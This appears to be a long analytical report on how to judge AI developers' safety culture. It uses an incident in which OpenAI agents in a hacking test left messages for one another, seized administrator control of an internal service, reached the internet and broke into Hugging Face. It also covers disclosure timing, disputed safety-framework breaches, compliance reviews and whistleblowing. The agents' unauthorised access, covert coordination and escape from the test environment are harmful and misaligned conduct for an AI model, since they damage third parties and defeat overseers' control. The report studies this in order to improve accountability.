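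OpenAI influenced the outside investigation in several other ways. It chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details about how the main model was trained. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

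OpenAI also added one of the seven questions METR agreed to answer, asking whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The test had contributed. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The question was reasonable and the answer useful, but investigators tend to find causes where they look, and this question directed METR towards a cause outside OpenAI's management.

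### What happened before the breach

METR did not examine management decisions. It agreed with OpenAI to leave out the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned corrections. It also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's report does contain evidence about decisions, mostly in its timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before OpenAI's public disclosure |
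|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves its first message for other agents on an internal service | 70 |
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 56 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it | 24 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service, and take it offline | 16 |
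| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 14 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 10–8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 5 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 0 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) accurately reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, but we can learn more about OpenAI from some of those warnings than from others.

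The advice of 27 June is the easiest to condemn in hindsight, but it may also be the easiest to defend, because the responders were looking at a test of hacking ability, in which activity that resembles hacking is normal. Suppose that on-call staff see 500 such alerts a year and only one precedes a serious breach. Staff who let every test continue will be right 499 times, and an investigator will hear only about the other one. Even so, if stopping a test loses a day's work, letting them all continue is a bad policy if the breach does more damage than losing 500 days. To judge the advice fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received and what its rules told staff to do, and OpenAI gives neither.

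Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. It rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These were sensible repairs, but the agents still had the same tendency to look for a way out. They found a different flaw in the same service and reached the public internet within about a day. Fixing only the technical fault was very close to the mistake that the Columbia board warned about.

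The report also shows that important information did not reach the people who needed it. The responders on 27 June recognised that agents were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board, or of its significance, on 5 and 6 July. The Columbia board found a similar problem at NASA, where organisational barriers blocked critical safety information.

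These facts show that communication was weak, but not why. The on-call team may have had too many alerts, there may have been no clear rule about who could stop a test, or managers may have wanted results before a product launch. Only the last explanation would mean that managers had put speed ahead of safety. Whether they did is the most important thing to establish when judging safety culture, and neither report contains evidence for or against it. OpenAI writes that it is reviewing its response processes separately.

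OpenAI's choice of causes also draws attention away from these decisions. The company attributes the agents' misbehaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. All three were causes, but so was the decision to resume testing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (training models to act as their developers intend) as a failure of security, but neither category includes management.

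Readers can sometimes learn more about a developer from its planned corrections than from its account of what went wrong. OpenAI's planned corrections go further than its diagnosis. It intends to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in a response and who has the right to pause or end a test. The plan to clarify those rights suggests that not everyone understood them on 27 June.

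OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions given to the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR partly fills this gap by finding that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended method, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI forgot to forbid the behaviour.

### How long did OpenAI take?

Whether OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly depends on which event you count from. The company announced it publicly one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, 16 days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service, and 56 days after one of its teams first noticed the unauthorised messages. A spokesperson who cited the first figure and a critic who cited the last would both be telling the truth.

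It helps to separate detection from disclosure. The main attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to recognise its involvement, which suggests poor monitoring. It disclosed its involvement a day later, which gives no sign of concealment. Hugging Face had already detected the attack and announced it four days before OpenAI recognised its own part. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned of its involvement when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

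The starting point could also matter legally, because California's 15-day reporting limit runs from discovery. If the events of July met the law's definition, the deadline would have been 20 July counting from 5 July, or 4 August counting from 20 July. Using the later date would give more time to a developer that is slow to recognise what its own staff have seen.

Another OpenAI case, which involved the Australian Medicare portal, had a much longer gap. OpenAI reported the event on 10 September, 84 days after it happened on 18 June. What that delay shows depends on when OpenAI first noticed the event. If it noticed on 9 September, its monitoring failed for 83 days but it then reported promptly. It would be far worse evidence about OpenAI's culture if the company noticed on 19 June and kept quiet for 83 days.

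### One incident, three or fifteen?

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving besides the Hugging Face breach, across all the major AI companies. It also reports that Anthropic has described incidents in which its own agents escaped from test environments. METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such events and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

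An assessor comparing these companies would first have to decide what to count. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. An assessor could therefore count one disclosure, three organisations or 15 systems.

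| What the assessor counts | Anthropic's total | What the total is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test set-ups | 1 | Judging how often Anthropic makes this kind of mistake |
| Organisations breached | 3 | Working out who needs to be told |
| Systems that ran the software | 15 | Estimating how far the damage spread |

These totals are all correct, but a comparison is misleading if it uses different units for different companies. Counting Anthropic's 15 systems but recording the Hugging Face breach as one event would make Anthropic look 15 times worse than OpenAI. Comparing Anthropic's single faulty set-up with OpenAI's 700 attacking agents would instead make OpenAI look 700 times worse.

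Contractors also make incidents harder to count. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. If the same contractor supplied a faulty test environment to two developers, one mistake would appear in both of their incident records. That mistake would be weak evidence about how either developer builds its own tests, but an investigator could still ask whether each had checked the environment before running a model in it.

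### What is a prompt admission worth?

We would expect a company with a good safety culture to admit a failure quickly and pay to correct it. How much we can learn from these actions depends on whether a company with a poor safety culture would have done the same.

For the disclosure of 21 July, it probably would have. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and when OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI system. OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its involvement secret for long, and by speaking first it could present the breach in its own words. A company may even gain from such an admission. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, which is alarming but also suggests to customers that its models are very capable.

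The August report is better evidence of openness. Outsiders would have found it very hard to discover that on-call staff had advised against stopping the test on 27 June, or that an internal team had noticed the agents' messages a month earlier. OpenAI published both facts, and acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A company concerned only with its reputation would have been tempted to begin its account in July and leave them out. Publishing them doesn't prove that OpenAI is generally candid, because lawsuits or government inquiries might eventually have forced it to disclose them.

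How a company corrects its own account is also informative. OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) includes dated updates, so readers can see what the company knew at each stage. Dubach argues that such changes are not a sign of failure, but that altering the claims silently would be.

Corrections that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than announcements. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it. It also blocked the hacking test and began to rebuild the affected systems. However, only a small number of staff had used the research model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and earns revenue, would have been a much stronger signal. OpenAI says it treated the two models differently because the version of Sol on sale runs with safeguards that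 OpenAI had switched off for the test. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and METR did not check whether those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

Some of the corrections that OpenAI lists under the heading "Changes made" are, by its own account, still in development, including a tool for quickly shutting down tests across the company. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the test is easy because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Testing the monitoring on a new kind of misbehaviour would be fairer.

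The most promising correction is a new rule that outsiders may be able to check later. When a monitor raises a severe alert, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The test on 27 June continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop, whereas under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could show that it was safe to continue. If OpenAI has another serious incident, investigators can ask whether staff followed the rule, especially if a launch was close.

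NASA's history is a good reason to wait for that answer. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created the office within months, but its head never received that authority, and safety work still depended on the programmes for money. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia found the same weakness 17 years later.

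## How should a claim that a developer broke its own rules be judged?

If OpenAI's staff ignore the new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, critics will say that the company broke its own rules. People use that phrase whether a developer has broken a law, a promise to the public, or an internal rule that outsiders have never seen. A developer can also weaken a rule just in time to avoid breaking it, which isn't a violation but may be equally good evidence about its culture.

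| Claim | Text to check | Conduct to show | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of law | The statute, and any policy it obliges the developer to follow | What the developer did, to a legal standard of proof | A court, usually after a regulator or prosecutor brings a case |
| Breach of a public commitment | The promise as it stood on the day | What the developer did, mostly from its own disclosures | Nobody with formal authority |
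| Breach of an internal rule | An unpublished policy | Records or testimony from inside | The developer's managers and board, unless a court obtains the evidence |
| Rule weakened before a breach | The old and new versions, with dates | The change, and what the developer was about to do | Nobody, since there is no breach |

A critic should also find out how the developer interprets its own rule. The people who wrote the rule may know what they meant, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient reading.

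One act can fit several rows. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking a promise in a framework can also break the law if it happened in January 2026 or later.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying models by how dangerous they could be. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars the release of a High model until safeguards are in place.

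Within days, a non-profit watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI did apply some safeguards against people misusing the model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to divert suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

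The two sides disagree about when the framework requires this second kind of safeguard. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project thinks a High rating in cybersecurity is enough. OpenAI says the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. But OpenAI took that phrase from the safety report it published with the model, and it concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him.

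There is a sensible case for OpenAI's rule as OpenAI reads it, because a model that is good at hacking but soon loses track of what it is doing can't do much damage by itself. The timing of OpenAI's explanation is harder to defend. If a company can decide what a rule means on the day it releases a model, the rule doesn't restrict the release very much. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand, and this seems right even if OpenAI's reading is correct.

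Even on OpenAI's reading of the rule, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI says that indirect tests showed the model lacked this ability and that internal experts confirmed the finding, but it admits that it has no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That ranking shows the earlier model outperformed its competitors, but it doesn't show the model had enough autonomy to trigger the rule.

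| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has it |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading is right | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's reading is right | No breach | Breach |

The table assumes that OpenAI did not apply the disputed safeguards. OpenAI's reported defence was that it didn't have to, which holds only if it is right about both the wording and the model. A reader might think OpenAI has a 60% chance of being right about the wording and a 70% chance of being right about the model. If the two questions are independent, the chance that OpenAI complied is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The reader can therefore think that OpenAI is probably right on each point and still conclude that it probably broke the rule.

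A breach of this kind would not show that OpenAI acted in bad faith, because someone at the company could have read an unclear sentence in the convenient way and believed that reading. To judge whether that happened, an investigator would need to know whether anyone at OpenAI raised the question before the release, and what answer they got.

### What the authorities have done

Neither the California attorney general nor a court has published a finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

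*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a simpler allegation, which the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The company then published reports on GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, none of which contained any of these ratings.

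OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and calls that policy the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face. This allegation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether the ratings appear in the reports. OpenAI may have rated the models privately, but that wouldn't be a full defence, because Forlini reports that the company had committed to publishing its risk assessments.

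California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the suit doesn't confirm either of the Midas Project's allegations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the case and that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

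In the suit, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. Breaking an internal policy is not usually illegal, but misleading customers about safety can be, so the public assurances help make the alleged failure grounds for a legal claim. Proving such a claim is difficult even for a state. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

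The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general also blames the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He is trying to win a case, so this judgment deserves only as much weight as the evidence he eventually produces can support. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI ignored its own policies.

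### Scoring promises to the White House

Courts never rule on most public commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the White House, including testing models for dangers and reporting their limitations. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this from public documents.

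The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording for each. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, and counted only what they had found by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

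| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The 37% given for Adobe in the paper's text must be a misprint, because three of the paper's own averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. The average across all companies was 53%.

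A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, and only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, so the scores don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, but a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators for this commitment, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

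The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The lower one must be right. Only five of the 16 companies scored any points, and none met all three indicators, so the average could be at most 5 × 66.7% / 16, or 20.8%.

Some points are also too easy to earn. A company that makes no audio or image models automatically satisfies all four indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images, which adds 13 percentage points to its score. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct contradicted it. Their scores therefore measure how much evidence of effort a company has published, which is useful to know but a poor guide to how often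 it breaks its commitments.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague commitments. Because two researchers can study the same promise and the same documents and still disagree about whether a company kept it, an accusation that the company broke it needs more evidence than a quotation from the promise.

### When is a safety report late?

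Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how one missing definition can prolong a dispute. Google had promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models, and made further transparency commitments at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments.

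Google had called the March version experimental and said it would publish documentation when the model became generally available, which happened in June. If deployment means general availability, the model card was two months early. The parliamentarians wanted deployment to mean the day the public could first use a model.

The critics' definition fits the purpose of a safety report better, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. But the White House commitment set no deadline, so it is hard to call the card late under it. A fairer criticism is that Google let the public use a powerful model for three weeks without the information needed to judge its safety. That criticism doesn't require proof of a violation, so it would be valid even if Google's reading were correct.

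### Rules that change before anyone breaks them

A developer can avoid a violation by changing the rule first. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

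Suppose Anthropic trains a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready, and a competitor is close behind. Continuing would have been a serious violation of the old policy but would be permitted under the new one. A list of violations would therefore show an improvement, even though the danger to the public is the same.

The companies mainly argue that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will lead the field and the pause may make nobody safer. Other companies have adopted similar reasoning. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) observes that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released.

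The argument is reasonable for one company, but it works badly when every company uses it. If four developers are level and each will pause only when it is clearly ahead, none of them will pause. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company had a "significant" lead, even if they can tell whether it stopped training, especially when the most advanced models are unreleased.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their pause pledges, and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those views are a reason to check the reviewers' judgement of how much the changes matter, but not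 to doubt that the pledges changed, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

Developers need to revise their rules because a threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger that researchers now understand better. A company that openly drops a promise it no longer intends to keep is more honest than one that leaves the promise on its website and ignores it. SB 53 also allows revision. As Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan, a company can change its plan as needed but must not violate it or lie about it.

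The timing and direction of a rule change help distinguish learning from evasion. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when Astra was approaching the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The timing looks suspicious because a company about to cross a threshold has a motive to move it. But OpenAI also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, and it later classified Astra as Critical. It probably would have done neither if it had only been trying to escape its own rule.

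Anthropic's change is harder to explain as learning. Competition between AI developers was already well known when the company made its pledge, so it could have included the exception from the start. Perhaps it expected competitors or governments to adopt similar limits, and changed its mind when they didn't. That would make the change understandable, but it would also mean the original pledge was less firm than it looked. An assessor deciding how far to trust a developer's current promises should record the rules it has changed as well as those it has broken.

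### Why clear rules produce more violations

Critics can find more violations when a company's promises are precise. The Midas Project had to open only three reports to test OpenAI's promise to rate every model, but no outsider could prove that a company had done too little to meet the White House commitment to "advancing privacy".

Suppose two developers each make 40 promises. Developer A writes all 40 precisely and keeps 38, so a diligent critic will find two violations. Developer B writes only four precisely and keeps three of those, so the critic will find one. B's other 36 promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether it kept them. B has half as many known violations as A, although it broke 25% of its testable promises and A broke 5%.

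Like the number of incidents, the number of violations therefore needs a denominator. An assessor can list the promises that are clear enough to test and report what share of them the developer kept. B's 36 vague promises should count against it separately, as a fault in its framework.

SB 53 may make developers' rules vaguer. Developers choose most of their own rules and can be fined for breaking them, so a cautious lawyer will recommend fewer numbers and more phrases like "where appropriate". Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily if critics treat every violation they find as proof of a bad culture.

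Self-reported violations deserve even more care. A developer that admits it missed a required test must have checked its own compliance, recorded the failure and decided to disclose it, so a company that never checks will have no violations to report. If one developer reports that it finished a safety test three days late, while its competitor reports full compliance but has never audited its tests, the late developer has given better evidence that it takes the rule seriously. A long series of such admissions with no improvement would soon outweigh that evidence.

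However, admitting failures can hurt a developer. OpenAI told the California attorney general that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The attorney general then publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", though International Business Times UK notes that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI deserves less credit than a company that volunteers such a number, because it gave the figure to an office that was investigating it and allegedly refused to provide details of all the cases. Even so, the way the figure was used may make other developers less willing to disclose their own.

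### Third-party compliance reviews

Outsiders could settle more of these disputes if someone independent checked the facts inside the company. Homewood and colleagues define a compliance review as an external party's assessment of whether a developer is following its own safety framework, and they describe three levels of ambition for such reviews. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning them.

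| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is meant to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
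| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control is a specific step that a reviewer can check. Turning OpenAI's rule on High models into controls would have meant writing down whether a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the disputed safeguards. That would have exposed the ambiguity before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, when OpenAI could still have fixed it without appearing to excuse itself. A minimalist reviewer would have used the same unclear framework and mostly the same sort of documents as the Midas Project, so they would probably have missed the problem, and the public would then have learned only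 that a review had happened.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it, since research on audits suggests that employees perform better when they expect to be audited. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with senior managers. But employees may censor themselves if they think their answers will reach their boss.

The researchers take the security risk seriously, citing a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services discovered a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, limiting what each one can see and logging every file they open. Reviews also cost money and take up managers' time, which will burden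 a small developer more than Google.

California legislators removed mandatory third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before they passed it. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* warned that catching a company would then depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach more favourably, saying that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The Midas Project's September allegation shows that outsiders can catch some breaches without an insider, but only when the missing evidence should have been public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used the same method to find out whether staff had skipped an internal test.

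Even a thorough compliance review doesn't establish that a company is safe. Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks if everyone followed it. If Anthropic continued to develop a dangerous model without adequate safeguards because a competitor was close behind, a compliance reviewer could correctly report that the company had followed its policy on pauses.

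## What do staff testimony, departures and surveys reveal?

Employees often know things that a compliance reviewer would struggle to find in a document, such as how a manager reacted to a request to delay a release. The Future of Life Institute tries to capture this knowledge in its AI Safety Index with an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". The institute uses it to judge whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with confidence that the company will address them. Written whistleblowing policies have their own indicators within the same governance grade, because staff may be too afraid to use even a good policy.

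### What the institute looks for

The institute lists six kinds of evidence and describes best practice for most of them. A company can meet each of these benchmarks for good or bad reasons.

| Kind of evidence | Benchmark | How a company with a poor culture could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing cases | No credible case of retaliation in the last 24 months | Nobody dared to report anything |
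| Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements | A public promise not to enforce old agreements on safety topics | Former staff don't trust the promise |
| Signals from leaders | Leaders praise internal critics | They praise only harmless criticism |
| Outside evidence that staff feel safe to speak | At least 70% of staff agree in an anonymised survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear | The most worried staff have already left |
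| Leaks of safety information | Few leaks, because the company deals with problems internally | Staff are afraid of being caught |
| Departures linked to safety | None stated | |

Leaks are especially hard to interpret. In July 2025, insiders at xAI gave Business Insider documents about "Project Skippy", in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces for training its Grok chatbot. The leak suggests that some staff didn't expect internal complaints to work. But they were willing to risk talking to a journalist, and a company whose staff were too frightened to do that would have a cleaner record than xAI.

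To interpret an absence of leaks, an assessor could find out how many concerns employees raised internally and what happened to them. The absence would be reassuring if staff had raised 200 concerns in a year and managers had acted on most of them, but not if staff had raised only two. The Future of Life Institute looked for signs that companies regularly measure such things, including the outcomes of reports and cases of retaliation, and gave all nine companies a zero.

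For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found "no public or media record" of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over secrecy agreements or leaks. Retaliation becomes public only if the employee speaks out and a journalist takes an interest. If a company had retaliated against five employees, and each case had an independent one in ten chance of reaching the press, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none did. Even a company that regularly punishes critics would then be more likely than not to have a clean record.

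The institute recommends giving evidence from the last 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, to reward companies that reform. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's disputes with its staff, which peaked in June 2024, were about to lose half their weight. This is fair if OpenAI has changed, but it would also help a company that had only stopped attracting attention.

### Disputes that have little to do with AI safety

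Many of the cases on the institute's sheet are employment disputes of a kind that any large company might have.

| Company | What the employee did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An executive opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT | OpenAI fired her in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination |
| Google DeepMind | An engineer protested against military AI work for Israel | He claims unfair dismissal, and Google disputes his account |
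| Google | A sales employee reported a manager's behaviour towards clients | She claimed retaliation, and a judge dismissed all her claims |
| Google Cloud | A director says he reported his supervisor's misconduct | He sued, alleging retaliation |
| Meta | A former policy director wrote a critical memoir | An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting it |
| xAI | Insiders leaked the Project Skippy documents | By late 2025 xAI had not responded publicly |
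| Alibaba | An employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in 2021 | Alibaba fired the manager, then fired her |

None of these seven cases is about a skipped safety test or a dangerous model, but some are still relevant, because an employee who sees a colleague punished for one kind of complaint may keep quiet about another. Alibaba is the clearest example. It also dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the accusation internally, and anyone there who later found a fault in an AI model would probably have remembered those dismissals.

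The Google sales case should count for very little, since the employee lost. The institute lists both that case and the Google Cloud case under Google DeepMind, but neither involved the laboratory. Google has far more employees than Google DeepMind, so including disputes from the whole company makes the laboratory's record look worse than that of Mistral, which has no such parent.

OpenAI dismissed the executive after she objected to a feature of an AI product, but this order of events doesn't show that she lost her job because of her objection. An investigator would want to know when the discrimination complaint arose, who decided to dismiss her and whether other opponents of the feature kept their jobs. Until those facts are known, an assessor should record both her objection and OpenAI's stated reason without assuming that either explains the dismissal.

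### Who can afford to speak?

The value of testimony depends on who was free to give it, what they stood to lose by giving it and what they could see. OpenAI's disputes in 2024 show how much the potential loss matters. The Future of Life Institute describes resignations over safety and public arguments about non-disparagement clauses and about clawback clauses, which let the company take back a former employee's shares. The arguments led to the "Right to Warn" campaign for stronger whistleblower rights in June 2024.

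A departing researcher may hold shares worth $2 million that she will lose if she criticises the company. If she keeps quiet, she may have no complaints, or she may have a serious one that she doesn't think is worth losing $2 million over. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from her silence. If she gives up the shares and speaks, we can be fairly sure that she means what she says, but she could still be wrong, particularly about teams she never worked with.

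OpenAI's terms now appear to be looser. In the institute's survey, the company wrote that it has no non-disparagement clauses except where it and an employee have each agreed not to criticise the other. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit public disclosure, but they allow reports inside the company and to regulators. A former employee who knew of a skipped test could therefore report it to a regulator, but might break her contract by telling a journalist or the institute. Even a small number of mutual agreements could matter if OpenAI mostly signs them with senior people who leave on bad terms.

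Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, but Meta is still enforcing one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former policy director in the table, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The US labour board had earlier ruled some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal. The case is good evidence about Meta's reporting culture, because employees can see the penalty they might face for speaking out. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety, because a policy director would have seen how executives dealt with governments but probably not how engineers tested models.

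Staff can sign open letters while they are still employed. In October 2025 a broad coalition published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute counted six current Anthropic employees, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI among the signatories. It found none of those companies' leaders on the list, though Z.ai's chief executive signed.

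Nobody needed inside knowledge to sign that statement, because it concerned a future technology and not any company's conduct. The signatures show that some employees will disagree with their employers' plans under their own names. That could be a sign that their employers tolerate dissent, especially if signatories are later promoted. But a count of signatories who still work at a company can't show whether it pushed others out, because it leaves out anyone who lost their job.

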